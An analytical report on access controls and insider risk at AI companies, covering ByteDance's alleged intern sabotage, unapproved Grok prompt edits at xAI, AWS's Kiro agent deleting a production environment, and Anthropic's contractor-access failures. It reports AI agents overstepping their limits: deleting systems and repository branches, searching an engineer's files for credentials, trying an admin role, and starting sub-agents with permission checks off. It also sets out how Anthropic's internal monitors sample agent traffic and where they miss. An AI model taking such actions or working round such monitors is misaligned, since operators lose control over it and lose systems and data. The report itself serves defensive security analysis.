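Outsiders can confirm that independent auditors have examined Anthropic's general security. Anthropic holds several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. These certifications cover security practices common to many kinds of company and don't establish that two people approved every use of Claude's weights.

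Anthropic also hired outside experts to review the early design of its ASL-3 controls. It said they suggested important improvements, but it hasn't published their findings. In the same account, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some people or programs could evidently avoid some of the controls in May 2025. Anthropic didn't specify whether two-party control was one of them.

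Some secrecy is justified, since a thief who knew the exact limit on outgoing data could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. Anthropic could still help outsiders, without revealing much, by publishing how many people can request the weights, how many can approve requests, what share of requests they refuse and how many exceptions remain.

The best evidence would come from a test RAND recommends at SL3, in which a company gives a skilled outside team an ordinary employee's credentials and plenty of money, and asks it to steal the weights. To test two-party control, the company should also give the team the account of an engineer who is allowed to request access, because Anthropic left that insider out of scope. The team could then report whether an approver stopped it, how much data it got out and how long the security staff took to notice.

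## Changes made by one person at ByteDance and xAI

Anthropic's two-party control and limits on outgoing data guard against theft but do little about an insider who alters how a model trains or answers users. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging a research team's training runs in June and July 2024. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, unapproved changes to the Grok chatbot's instructions reached the public in February and May 2025.

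### ByteDance's allegation

The ByteDance story began as a rumour in October 2024, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that a trainee had planted harmful code in the company's training system and altered its settings. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reported that some posts estimated the damage at up to $10 million. Others claimed that the trainee had sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing.

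ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with a training task. It said he had worked on its commercial technology team and that the interference had not affected its large models, commercial projects or online business. It also called claims that the incident involved 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

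ByteDance's lawsuit became public in November. The company wanted 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing had agreed to hear the case. Lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but suing an intern for so much is unusual, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum matched direct losses such as wasted computing power.

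If an hour on one processor cost $2, running 8,000 processors throughout June and July (1,464 hours) would have cost about $23 million, in line with the rumoured losses. The $1.1 million in the lawsuit would have paid for about 375 processors over the same period. The price is an assumption, and ByteDance may have counted other losses, but the smaller sum is consistent with its claim that the damage stayed within one research project.

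ByteDance claimed in an internal notice that the intern acted because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. The same article reported that he repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation. The act, the dates and the motive therefore all rest on ByteDance's account. The newspaper's headline presented the sabotage as fact, and Rogelberg's headline presented the rumoured $10 million figure as fact.

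The press does not appear to have reported a judgment in the case. Xu (2024) reported in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave an award in December 2024 to a paper the intern had co-authored, which came from ByteDance's commercial technology department and Peking University. The award suggests that an intern at an AI company may be a skilled researcher doing the same work as permanent staff, possibly with the same access. It has no bearing on whether this intern tampered with anyone's code.

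### What the intern could have done alone

If the allegation is true, the intern was in effect the requester, approver and operator for a change to other people's work. Those three roles include two of the highest-priority pairs in the earlier table. If the rumour about the meetings is also true, he could have learned which explanations his colleagues had ruled out and adjusted his methods.

ByteDance hasn't disclosed what permissions he had, whether code for training runs needed a second person's approval, or how it traced the changes to him. He might have been free to edit shared code without review, or he might have persuaded a colleague to approve a change that looked harmless. A review requirement would help in the first case, but in the second the company would already have had one.

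It is also unclear who noticed the problem or how long that took. Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise because research experiments often fail for ordinary reasons. A bank's validator can compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults, but a researcher trying a new training method doesn't know what result to expect. If someone alters her code, she may conclude that her idea was bad.

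The simplest precaution is to let each researcher edit only their own experiments and to require review before anyone changes shared code. The training system can also record a hash of the code used in each run. When a run fails for no clear reason, the team can repeat part of it from the reviewed code, on machines that its members can't alter. A different result would be a reason to look for tampering. Repeating part of a run takes extra computing time and would miss sabotage that takes effect only late in the run, but the extra time is small compared with two months of wasted experiments.

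### Grok's instructions in February 2025

Grok answers questions in its own app. It also replies in public posts on the social network X when users tag it, so a bad edit to its system prompt soon becomes visible there.

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of a new instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI. VentureBeat quoted him as saying he wished the employee had asked for confirmation before making the change.

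By Babuschkin's account, the employee meant well but proposed, approved and carried out the change alone. Employees seem to have been expected to ask a colleague first, but not required to, so a newcomer could overlook this step. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could change the prompt without review. Another X user insisted that they couldn't and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. The employee's own account isn't public.

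xAI removed the line after users complained. Babuschkin told critics that the system was working as it should, and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open, according to Fortune (2025). He was right that openness helped, since it let a stranger do a security analyst's job. But Walls could only find the instruction once it was already shaping Grok's answers. xAI had a way of noticing a bad change and apparently no reliable way of stopping one.

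### The change of 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions. Users had asked about a baseball player's salary, the changing name of the streaming service HBO Max and a picture of a dog.

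*New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC then reproduced it. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Deleting harmful posts is reasonable, but an auditor would need copies to work out how many people had seen them. xAI hasn't said whether it kept any.

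After not answering reporters for more than a day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said it had investigated thoroughly, but it didn't name the person responsible, explain the motive or say what happened to the staff involved. Grok produced a purported text of the new instruction, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often invent such details.

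The public noticed this change because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed, and some might have assumed Grok normally answered that way. A company that relies on users to find unauthorised edits will therefore tend to miss subtle ones.

### What "circumvented" could mean

xAI's most informative admission was that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted it. xAI therefore had a review process by May, at least on paper. The word covers several possible failures, and each would need a different repair.

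| What may have happened | What would help |
|---|---|
| An employee ignored a written rule and edited the live prompt | Nobody has permission to edit the live prompt directly |
| An administrator used a power to skip the review | A second person must agree before anyone uses that power |
| A colleague approved the change without reading it | The approver sees the exact words that changed, along with test results |
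| The author approved the change from another account | Each account belongs to one person, who proves it with a security key |
| The new text came from another program that helps build the prompt | Software compares the live prompt with the approved one |

In every case except the third, one person effectively requested, approved and carried out the change, whatever roles xAI had assigned. In the third, two people took part but only one thought about the change. The public evidence doesn't show which failure occurred. It also doesn't rule out an outsider using an employee's account, although xAI's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests that it blamed an insider.

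### Rules on paper and rules in software

A written review rule can fail even at a company where nearly everyone follows it. Suppose a company edits its prompts 50 times a year, and each edit has a 5% chance of skipping review because someone is in a hurry or thinks the change is trivial. Two or three unreviewed edits would go live in an average year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The unreviewed edits are likely to be worse than average, because someone who expects a colleague to object has the strongest reason to skip review.

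Software can enforce the rule by making it impossible for an ordinary account to put unreviewed text into the product. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. Engineers keep the prompt in a code repository and have no permission to edit the copy on the live servers.
2. An engineer proposes a change. Branch protection, a repository setting that blocks changes until they meet set conditions, requires approval from someone else.
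3. If the engineer edits the text after approval, the approval lapses.
4. A deployment program copies the approved text to the live servers. No other account can write there.
5. A separate program keeps comparing the live text with the approved text and alerts the security analyst if they differ.

The February employee would have been stopped at the second step, or at least made to find a colleague. 

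Anyone whose account can switch off branch protection can still avoid the review. Software also cannot check whether an approver has thought about the change. Companies therefore still need the written rule, which explains what a reviewer should look for and gives managers grounds to act when someone approves changes without reading them.

The usual argument against strict enforcement is that it could delay repairs in an emergency. A chatbot may start producing dangerous answers at three in the morning, when no second reviewer is awake. A good compromise is to let one person on duty restore an earlier approved prompt, but not write a new one. This would not have slowed xAI's repairs in February or May, because both times the company only needed to undo a change.

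### Did xAI keep its promises?

xAI promised three remedies in May 2025. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported.

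xAI partly kept the first promise, which is the easiest to check, by publishing prompts that May. In July, Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI edited the prompt to discourage this, and the developer Simon Willison (2025) could link to the exact change on GitHub.

But xAI's published record of Grok's prompts was incomplete. Earlier that month, Grok had posted antisemitic replies on X, which xAI blamed on old instructions that an update had accidentally reactivated. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, so outsiders could read only the prompts it remembered to post. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

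Updates later became less frequent. In late October 2025, the latest change to the prompts on xAI's GitHub page was from 2 September, and 46 comments or complaints and 25 proposed edits were still open. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, listed the last update as December 2025. xAI had either left its prompts unchanged for about five months or stopped publishing the changes. Even so, xAI and Anthropic were the only two of the nine companies in the index that published the system prompts of their deployed models.

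There is much less evidence about mandatory review. In a safety framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) counts system prompts among its safeguards, because they instruct Grok to refuse certain criminal requests and not to deceive users. The framework also describes role-based access control and real-time monitoring, but as protection against theft of important model information. It contains no rule about who must review a change to a prompt. xAI may have such a rule internally, but it hasn't published one or let an outside auditor report on it.

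The July incident also raises doubts about the monitoring team. The faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed up for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If a team was watching around the clock, it either failed to notice the replies or lacked the power to stop Grok quickly. A person on duty needs permission to pause the chatbot without waiting for a senior manager. A pause is easy to reverse, so giving one person this power is fairly safe.

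xAI traced July's fault to a change in the code surrounding the prompt and, unlike in May, did not suggest that someone had deliberately edited the prompt itself. A reviewer who looked only at the prompt file would have found nothing wrong. The company needs to check the complete text that the model receives, after every program that contributes to it has run.

### Testing and reviewing prompts

Companies can easily overlook prompts when deciding which assets to protect. A prompt is plain text, often in ordinary English, but it can be long enough for a reviewer to miss a bad line. Platformer cited a review of a 17,000-word prompt for Anthropic's Claude, which contained many short additions that fixed problems found after release. Anyone approving changes to a prompt that long needs software that highlights them.

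The effect of a new sentence on a model is hard to predict, so reviewers need to test a prompt change as well as read it. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* recommends treating prompts like models, releasing them in stages and using measurements to decide when to withdraw them. xAI could have used software to ask the new version of Grok a few hundred everyday questions and flag answers that brought up an unrelated political topic. The May change would almost certainly have failed this test. If a change passed, releasing it to 1% of users first would have exposed far fewer people to any remaining fault.

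Having a second person read each prompt change seems to require little extra work. The Future of Life Institute's counts for Claude's web and mobile apps total 25 prompt updates across 13 models since August 2024, or little more than one a month. The true number is probably higher, because the published prompts leave out descriptions of Claude's tools, but a second person could still read every change.

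A company can also change a chatbot's answers without editing its prompt. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said its prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. When someone asked for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". A strict rule for prompts alone could lead people to make the same change through an output filter or further training, so the company should require a second approval for those too.

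Outside supervision won't catch sudden edits either. xAI has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies include the system prompt in a report on each model. An official could use that report to check what xAI intended Grok to do, but not to detect that someone had changed the prompt overnight.

Reviewing a change also can't ensure that it is a good one. In July 2025, xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users accused the company of pushing Grok to the right. There is no sign that anyone evaded a review to make that change. A second employee could have read all of it and approved it because it was what the company wanted.

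## An AI agent with its engineer's permissions at Amazon

At ByteDance and xAI, people apparently made the unapproved changes themselves. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was using Kiro, an AI coding agent that AWS also sells to customers. AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was then interrupted in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

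### Two accounts of one interruption

The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", presumably the servers and settings on which Cost Explorer ran in that region. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

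A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The other involved Amazon Q Developer, an earlier coding assistant.

Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming a misconfigured role and arguing that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or without one. It said the event had affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

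With that denial, Amazon disputes where the second incident took place, but it hasn't denied that there was one. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, an AWS spokesperson then said it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its reply that Kiro had deleted anything. Amazon also called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted.

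The two accounts agree about the permissions. AWS told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper's sources said that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator. Amazon hasn't disputed that the engineer could act without a colleague's approval, and it made peer review mandatory afterwards. If a second approval was already normal, as the sources said, this role may have let the engineer bypass it, but AWS hasn't explained this.

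The argument over "user error" and "AI error" is mostly about blame. As Amazon says, the engineer could have deleted the environment by hand. But a person can hold an excessive permission for years without having a reason to use it, while an agent trying to finish a task may try anything that works. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

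### How an agent inherits permissions

An agent usually gets its permissions in a very ordinary way:

1. The engineer logs in and receives temporary credentials for her role.
2. She starts the agent in a session where it can use those credentials.
3. The agent composes a command and sends it to the cloud service with the credentials attached.
4. The cloud service checks whether the role allows the command. It doesn't check whether a person or a program wrote it.

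Suppose an agent needs three permissions to correct one setting: to read the configuration, change the setting and restart the service. The engineer's role has sixty, including permission to delete the whole environment, and the agent receives them all. The other 57 add risk without helping with the task. NIST warns about programs that run with more privileges than the people who start them, but that warning doesn't cover this case, because the agent has the same privileges as the engineer and they are still more than the task needs.

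Agents sometimes use permissions that nobody meant them to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. One agent deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. Another tried to alter the structure of a live database. A third got a login error and began searching the engineer's files for other credentials. An agent on an engineer's machine can therefore gain access beyond her current role through any credentials she has left where it can find them.

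*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a closer parallel to the AWS case. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it.

### Giving the agent its own role

The alternative is to give the agent a separate identity, with a role that contains only the three permissions its task needs. The cloud service should then allow a command only if both roles permit it:

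allowed permissions = agent's permissions ∩ engineer's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "the permissions that appear in both lists". With three on one list and sixty on the other, the agent can use at most three. If an administrator mistakenly adds a hundred more permissions to the engineer's role, the agent still can't use more than three. Checking both lists also stops a junior employee from using a powerful agent to do something her own role forbids. Because the agent has its own identity, the log can show whether a command came from the agent or the engineer.

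AWS announced a preview of separate identities for agents in December 2026, a year after the Cost Explorer interruption. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that each agent or program can get its own short-lived credentials instead of sharing a role with others. One type lasts at most an hour. The other lasts 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten that to one hour. Short expiry times limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but they don't stop an agent from deleting something before its credentials expire.

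AWS describes its principle as giving each agent an identity "with no more access than the person it's working for", according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Kiro already met that standard in December 2025, when it had the same access as its engineer. The principle sets an upper limit, but least privilege usually requires much less access, so someone still has to write a narrow role for the agent. KBY Technologies similarly notes that an agent under a broad role inherits all of that role's access, whatever the agent's identity is called.

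*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Kiro's developers use to investigate alarms in the system behind Kiro. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines, so it could recommend deleting an environment but couldn't use that access to do it. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on duty.

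Reads make up 96.9% of this agent's tool calls, so the team can put extra checks on the few calls that do anything else. The design suits diagnosis, but an agent that repairs things needs permission to change them, and its owners have to decide which changes it may make on its own.

### Why the engineer can't be the second person

AWS says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. This is useful, but it isn't two-person approval. If the engineer who starts the agent also answers its questions, she approves her own request. The agent doesn't count as a second person, because it acts on her instructions and with her credentials.

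Confirmation and approval catch different problems:

| What goes wrong | Can the engineer's confirmation catch it? | Can a colleague's approval catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a sensible instruction | Yes, if she reads the prompt | Yes, if the colleague sees the planned action |
| The engineer mistakes a live system for a test copy | Unlikely, since she still believes it when the prompt appears | Yes, if the colleague knows the system |
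| The engineer wants to do harm | No | Yes, unless she deceives the colleague |
| A thief controls her session | No, the thief can answer the prompt | Yes, if the colleague questions the request |

It isn't clear that Kiro asked anyone for permission before the Cost Explorer interruption. AWS described the default and said users configure which actions Kiro can take, but didn't say how this engineer had configured it. The senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

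Some tools now replace the user's confirmation with an automatic check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model examines risky commands and blocks those it considers dangerous or unauthorised. It isn't subject to fatigue, but much of its task is to judge whether the *user* authorised the action. If an engineer clearly instructs the agent to delete the wrong environment, the check may therefore allow it. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

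### How often people just say yes

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also accept nearly all the prompts if nearly all the commands were harmless.

In an experiment described in the August report, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

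The testers weren't working on their own code, and engineers may take more care with a live system. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943.

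By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

People are much more critical of plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A proposal to delete and rebuild Cost Explorer's environment is easier to judge than the fortieth command in a long session. These figures are all for Claude Code, and people may treat Kiro's prompts differently.

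### Mandatory peer review and its costs

After the December interruption, AWS introduced staff training, mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use) and other safeguards that it didn't describe. The Stack noted that AWS hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

AWS also hasn't said what the peer reviewer has to approve. If a colleague approves only the engineer's *access*, the engineer can start an agent, and the colleague may never learn that it plans to delete something. Anthropic's control on model weights has the same gap. If the colleague has to approve each *change*, they see the deletion before it happens. Either version fails if an agent submits the approval through the colleague's account.

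Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production. An agent with an engineer's permissions would then have to make changes through the same reviewed repository and deployment program that would have stopped xAI's February edit.

AWS has published nothing about the burden its rule imposes. For example, a hypothetical team that makes 40 production changes a week and spends ten minutes reviewing each would need just under seven hours a week for review. If agents tripled the number of changes, review would take 20 hours, or half of one person's working week. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, cites a Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms as support for his view that code is being written faster than people can read it.

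Reviewers may also be the first people to read the code. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. A reviewer who assumes the author has checked the details could miss a mistake that the author also missed.

Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, took its own precautions after a run of website outages in March 2026. NDTV reported that a senior executive announced "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems, and that the growing volume of AI-assisted code had strained ordinary review. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* described the measures as temporary. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The reports and the denial could both be true if the extra checks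 apply to every change on those systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. That would be the better rule, since Amazon itself argues that a person with a misconfigured role can do the same damage.

Narrower permissions for the AI tool would not have prevented one of the retail outages, because an engineer made the mistake by following inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer might have caught the mistake, but only by checking where the advice came from.

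Review also competes with pressure to work quickly. AWS wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely monitored adoption, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. The change gives engineers less reason to hand a task to an agent just to be seen using one.

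A company can limit the time spent on approvals by requiring a colleague's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent can read logs without approval, and can make small changes if the system can restore the old version automatically. Deleting a live environment should require a second person's approval even in an emergency. The usual exception for urgent repairs would be dangerous, because Kiro's deletion was apparently an attempt at a repair.

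## Contractors' access to Anthropic's models

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026 and covering events up to 15 July, Anthropic disclosed two failures in controlling contractors' access to its models. In the first, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors had broader access than expected. They conversed with Claude models and gave feedback on the answers, and for eleven months the models answered them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. In the second, a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which rate and annotate examples for training, used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among the most capable Anthropic had.

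### Eleven months without filters

The filters are classifiers, programs that read a conversation and stop the model if it seems to be helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic first released a model with them in May 2025. From then until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time, or roughly 400,000 a day.

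The cause was a flag, a setting that tells software how to treat traffic. Anthropic meant it only for internal use, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. The flag turned off the blocking and also the log of conversations that the classifiers would have caught. A security analyst checking for alerts from these platforms would have found none, whether or not any of the 50,000 contractors had misused the models.

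Most of the contractors probably needed much less access. Nobody needs an unfiltered model to rate a fixed set of answers, or to hold the ordinary open-ended conversations that the vast majority of them could have. But red-teamers, who deliberately try to get harmful answers, may need the filter off to see how the model behaves without it. That would justify an exemption for named testers on one project until a set date.

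It isn't clear that anyone approved the rest. The Next Web doesn't identify who set or approved the flag. Someone may have approved it for employees, and someone else may later have connected the feedback platforms to it. In that case, no approver considered whether 50,000 outsiders should have an unfiltered model.

Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to the vendors, so anyone approving their access would have had good reason to hesitate. Many vendors couldn't have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for people who might use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

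How Anthropic discovered the missing filters is also unclear. A tip about the second failure concerned the same platforms and arrived in the month the gap closed, so the investigation that followed may have exposed the gap.

### The contractors' key

In the second failure, a few contractors obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. Their jobs required particular models for particular tasks, but the key also worked for other models, including Mythos Preview. The biological classifiers weren't blocking anything there either. Nobody had approved the extra access, since the contractors weren't supposed to have the key.

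The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customers' data. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the access ran through a vendor's environment rather than the service Anthropic's customers use.

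SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 22 April that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. This may be the same incident, since the model, month and setting match.

Anthropic's two-party control and time-limited access protect the model weights, which these contractors never accessed. They only used the models, but that let them get unfiltered answers from one of the most capable AI systems in the world.

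Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but more than 99% of the two weeks that Mythos Preview was exposed had passed by then. Noticing the problem a day earlier would have shortened the exposure far more than halving the response time, which would have shortened it by 45 minutes.

### Watching is a separate job from approving

An approver can only decide on requests that reach her. The contractors with the key never made a request, and perhaps nobody asked to exempt the feedback platforms. Only someone monitoring how people used the models could have noticed either failure, so someone other than the approver needs to be responsible for detection.

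Anthropic's flag controlled both blocking and logging. Whoever used it to turn off blocking also turned off the logs the analyst relied on, probably without realising. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, recommends keeping logging on even when blocking is off. A separate service would record each request before letting it through, and another program would later check for gaps between the service's records and the log.

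The key is a different problem because some logs existed. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), Anthropic reviewed them afterwards to assess how the contractors had used the models. Neither he nor The Next Web identifies anyone who was reading the logs before the tip.

Even an attentive reader could have missed the misuse by looking only for dangerous content. A contractor who asks Mythos Preview to tidy a spreadsheet types nothing suspicious. The analyst would have to know that this contractor's work didn't include Mythos Preview. Several inexpensive checks would help:

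| What the analyst compares | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The number of requests on each platform with the number of filter results | Missing filters |
| A planted harmful request with the alert it should raise | Missing filters |
| The models each key uses with the models its owner's work requires | The contractors' key |
| Each key's daily use with what is normal for the job | The contractors' key, if they used it heavily |

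The first check is the simplest, and it would have raised an alarm on the first day because there were about 400,000 requests a day and no filter results.

The last check also matters for distillation, which means training another model on the answers. thezvi thinks the contractors with the key were unlikely to be working on biological weapons, and worries more about distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as involving roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. Collecting that many in two weeks would take about 700 a day, far more than one person would normally produce by hand.

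### The limits of Anthropic's own monitoring

Anthropic's most detailed monitoring figures cover its own staff's AI agents, which it checks for signs that a model is misbehaving. One monitor reads all output from the most common agents. Another also reads the instructions an agent received, but examines only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal API traffic involving tools. If each request has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, a program that makes 100 requests has an 18% chance of having at least one examined.

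Software then filters the results, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two cases it also removed most of the real problems.

Anthropic acknowledges that the system misses some agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it. It describes these only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

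These figures don't show how closely anyone watched the contractors. But outside news also prompted Anthropic to review another set of incidents, in which Claude models took harmful actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar.

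Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Exceptions that outlive their reason

In one accident from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Instructions left over from earlier work caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the problem. The company believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. ai.rud.is blames the accident on nobody having revisited the instructions.

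Exceptions tend to last because removing one is riskier for the person who does it than leaving it alone. Suppose an engineer exempts a test system from a filter for a two-week experiment, then moves to another team without removing the exemption. Nothing breaks, so nobody complains. A colleague who finds it a year later doesn't know why it exists, and people will blame her if removing it breaks something, so she leaves it in place. Another team may also copy the test system's settings, which extends the exemption to people its approver never considered.

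When an exception has an expiry date, whoever still needs it has to renew it. If Anthropic's flag had lapsed after 90 days on each platform, someone would have had to renew it in August 2025. At a steady rate, the contractors would have had about 36 million unfiltered exchanges by then, instead of 133 million. Because 36 million is still a lot, an exemption covering thousands of outsiders should last much less than 90 days. The filter also has to come back on automatically when the exemption expires, because people can ignore a reminder email.

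Periodic access reviews, which NIST includes under least privilege, catch exceptions that never had an expiry date. The reviewer checks whether each existing permission still has a purpose and an owner.

But a reviewer can ask the wrong question. If she had asked whether employees still needed the internal-use flag, the answer might well have been yes, and she would have renewed it. To find the vendor accounts, she would have had to look at the traffic that carried the flag, where tens of thousands of them would have been hard to miss. The list she reviews also has to be short enough to read.

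Neither measure deals fully with the stolen access, because the contractors' use of the key wasn't on any list of approved permissions. A key that expired after a day would have limited each theft, but the contractors might have obtained another.

### How much harm did the failures do?

Anthropic investigated the missing filters by having Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the affected platforms. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same systems, and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

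Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. thezvi agrees that sustained use is more dangerous but argues that a single conversation could matter, because a person making a weapon may be stuck on only one step.

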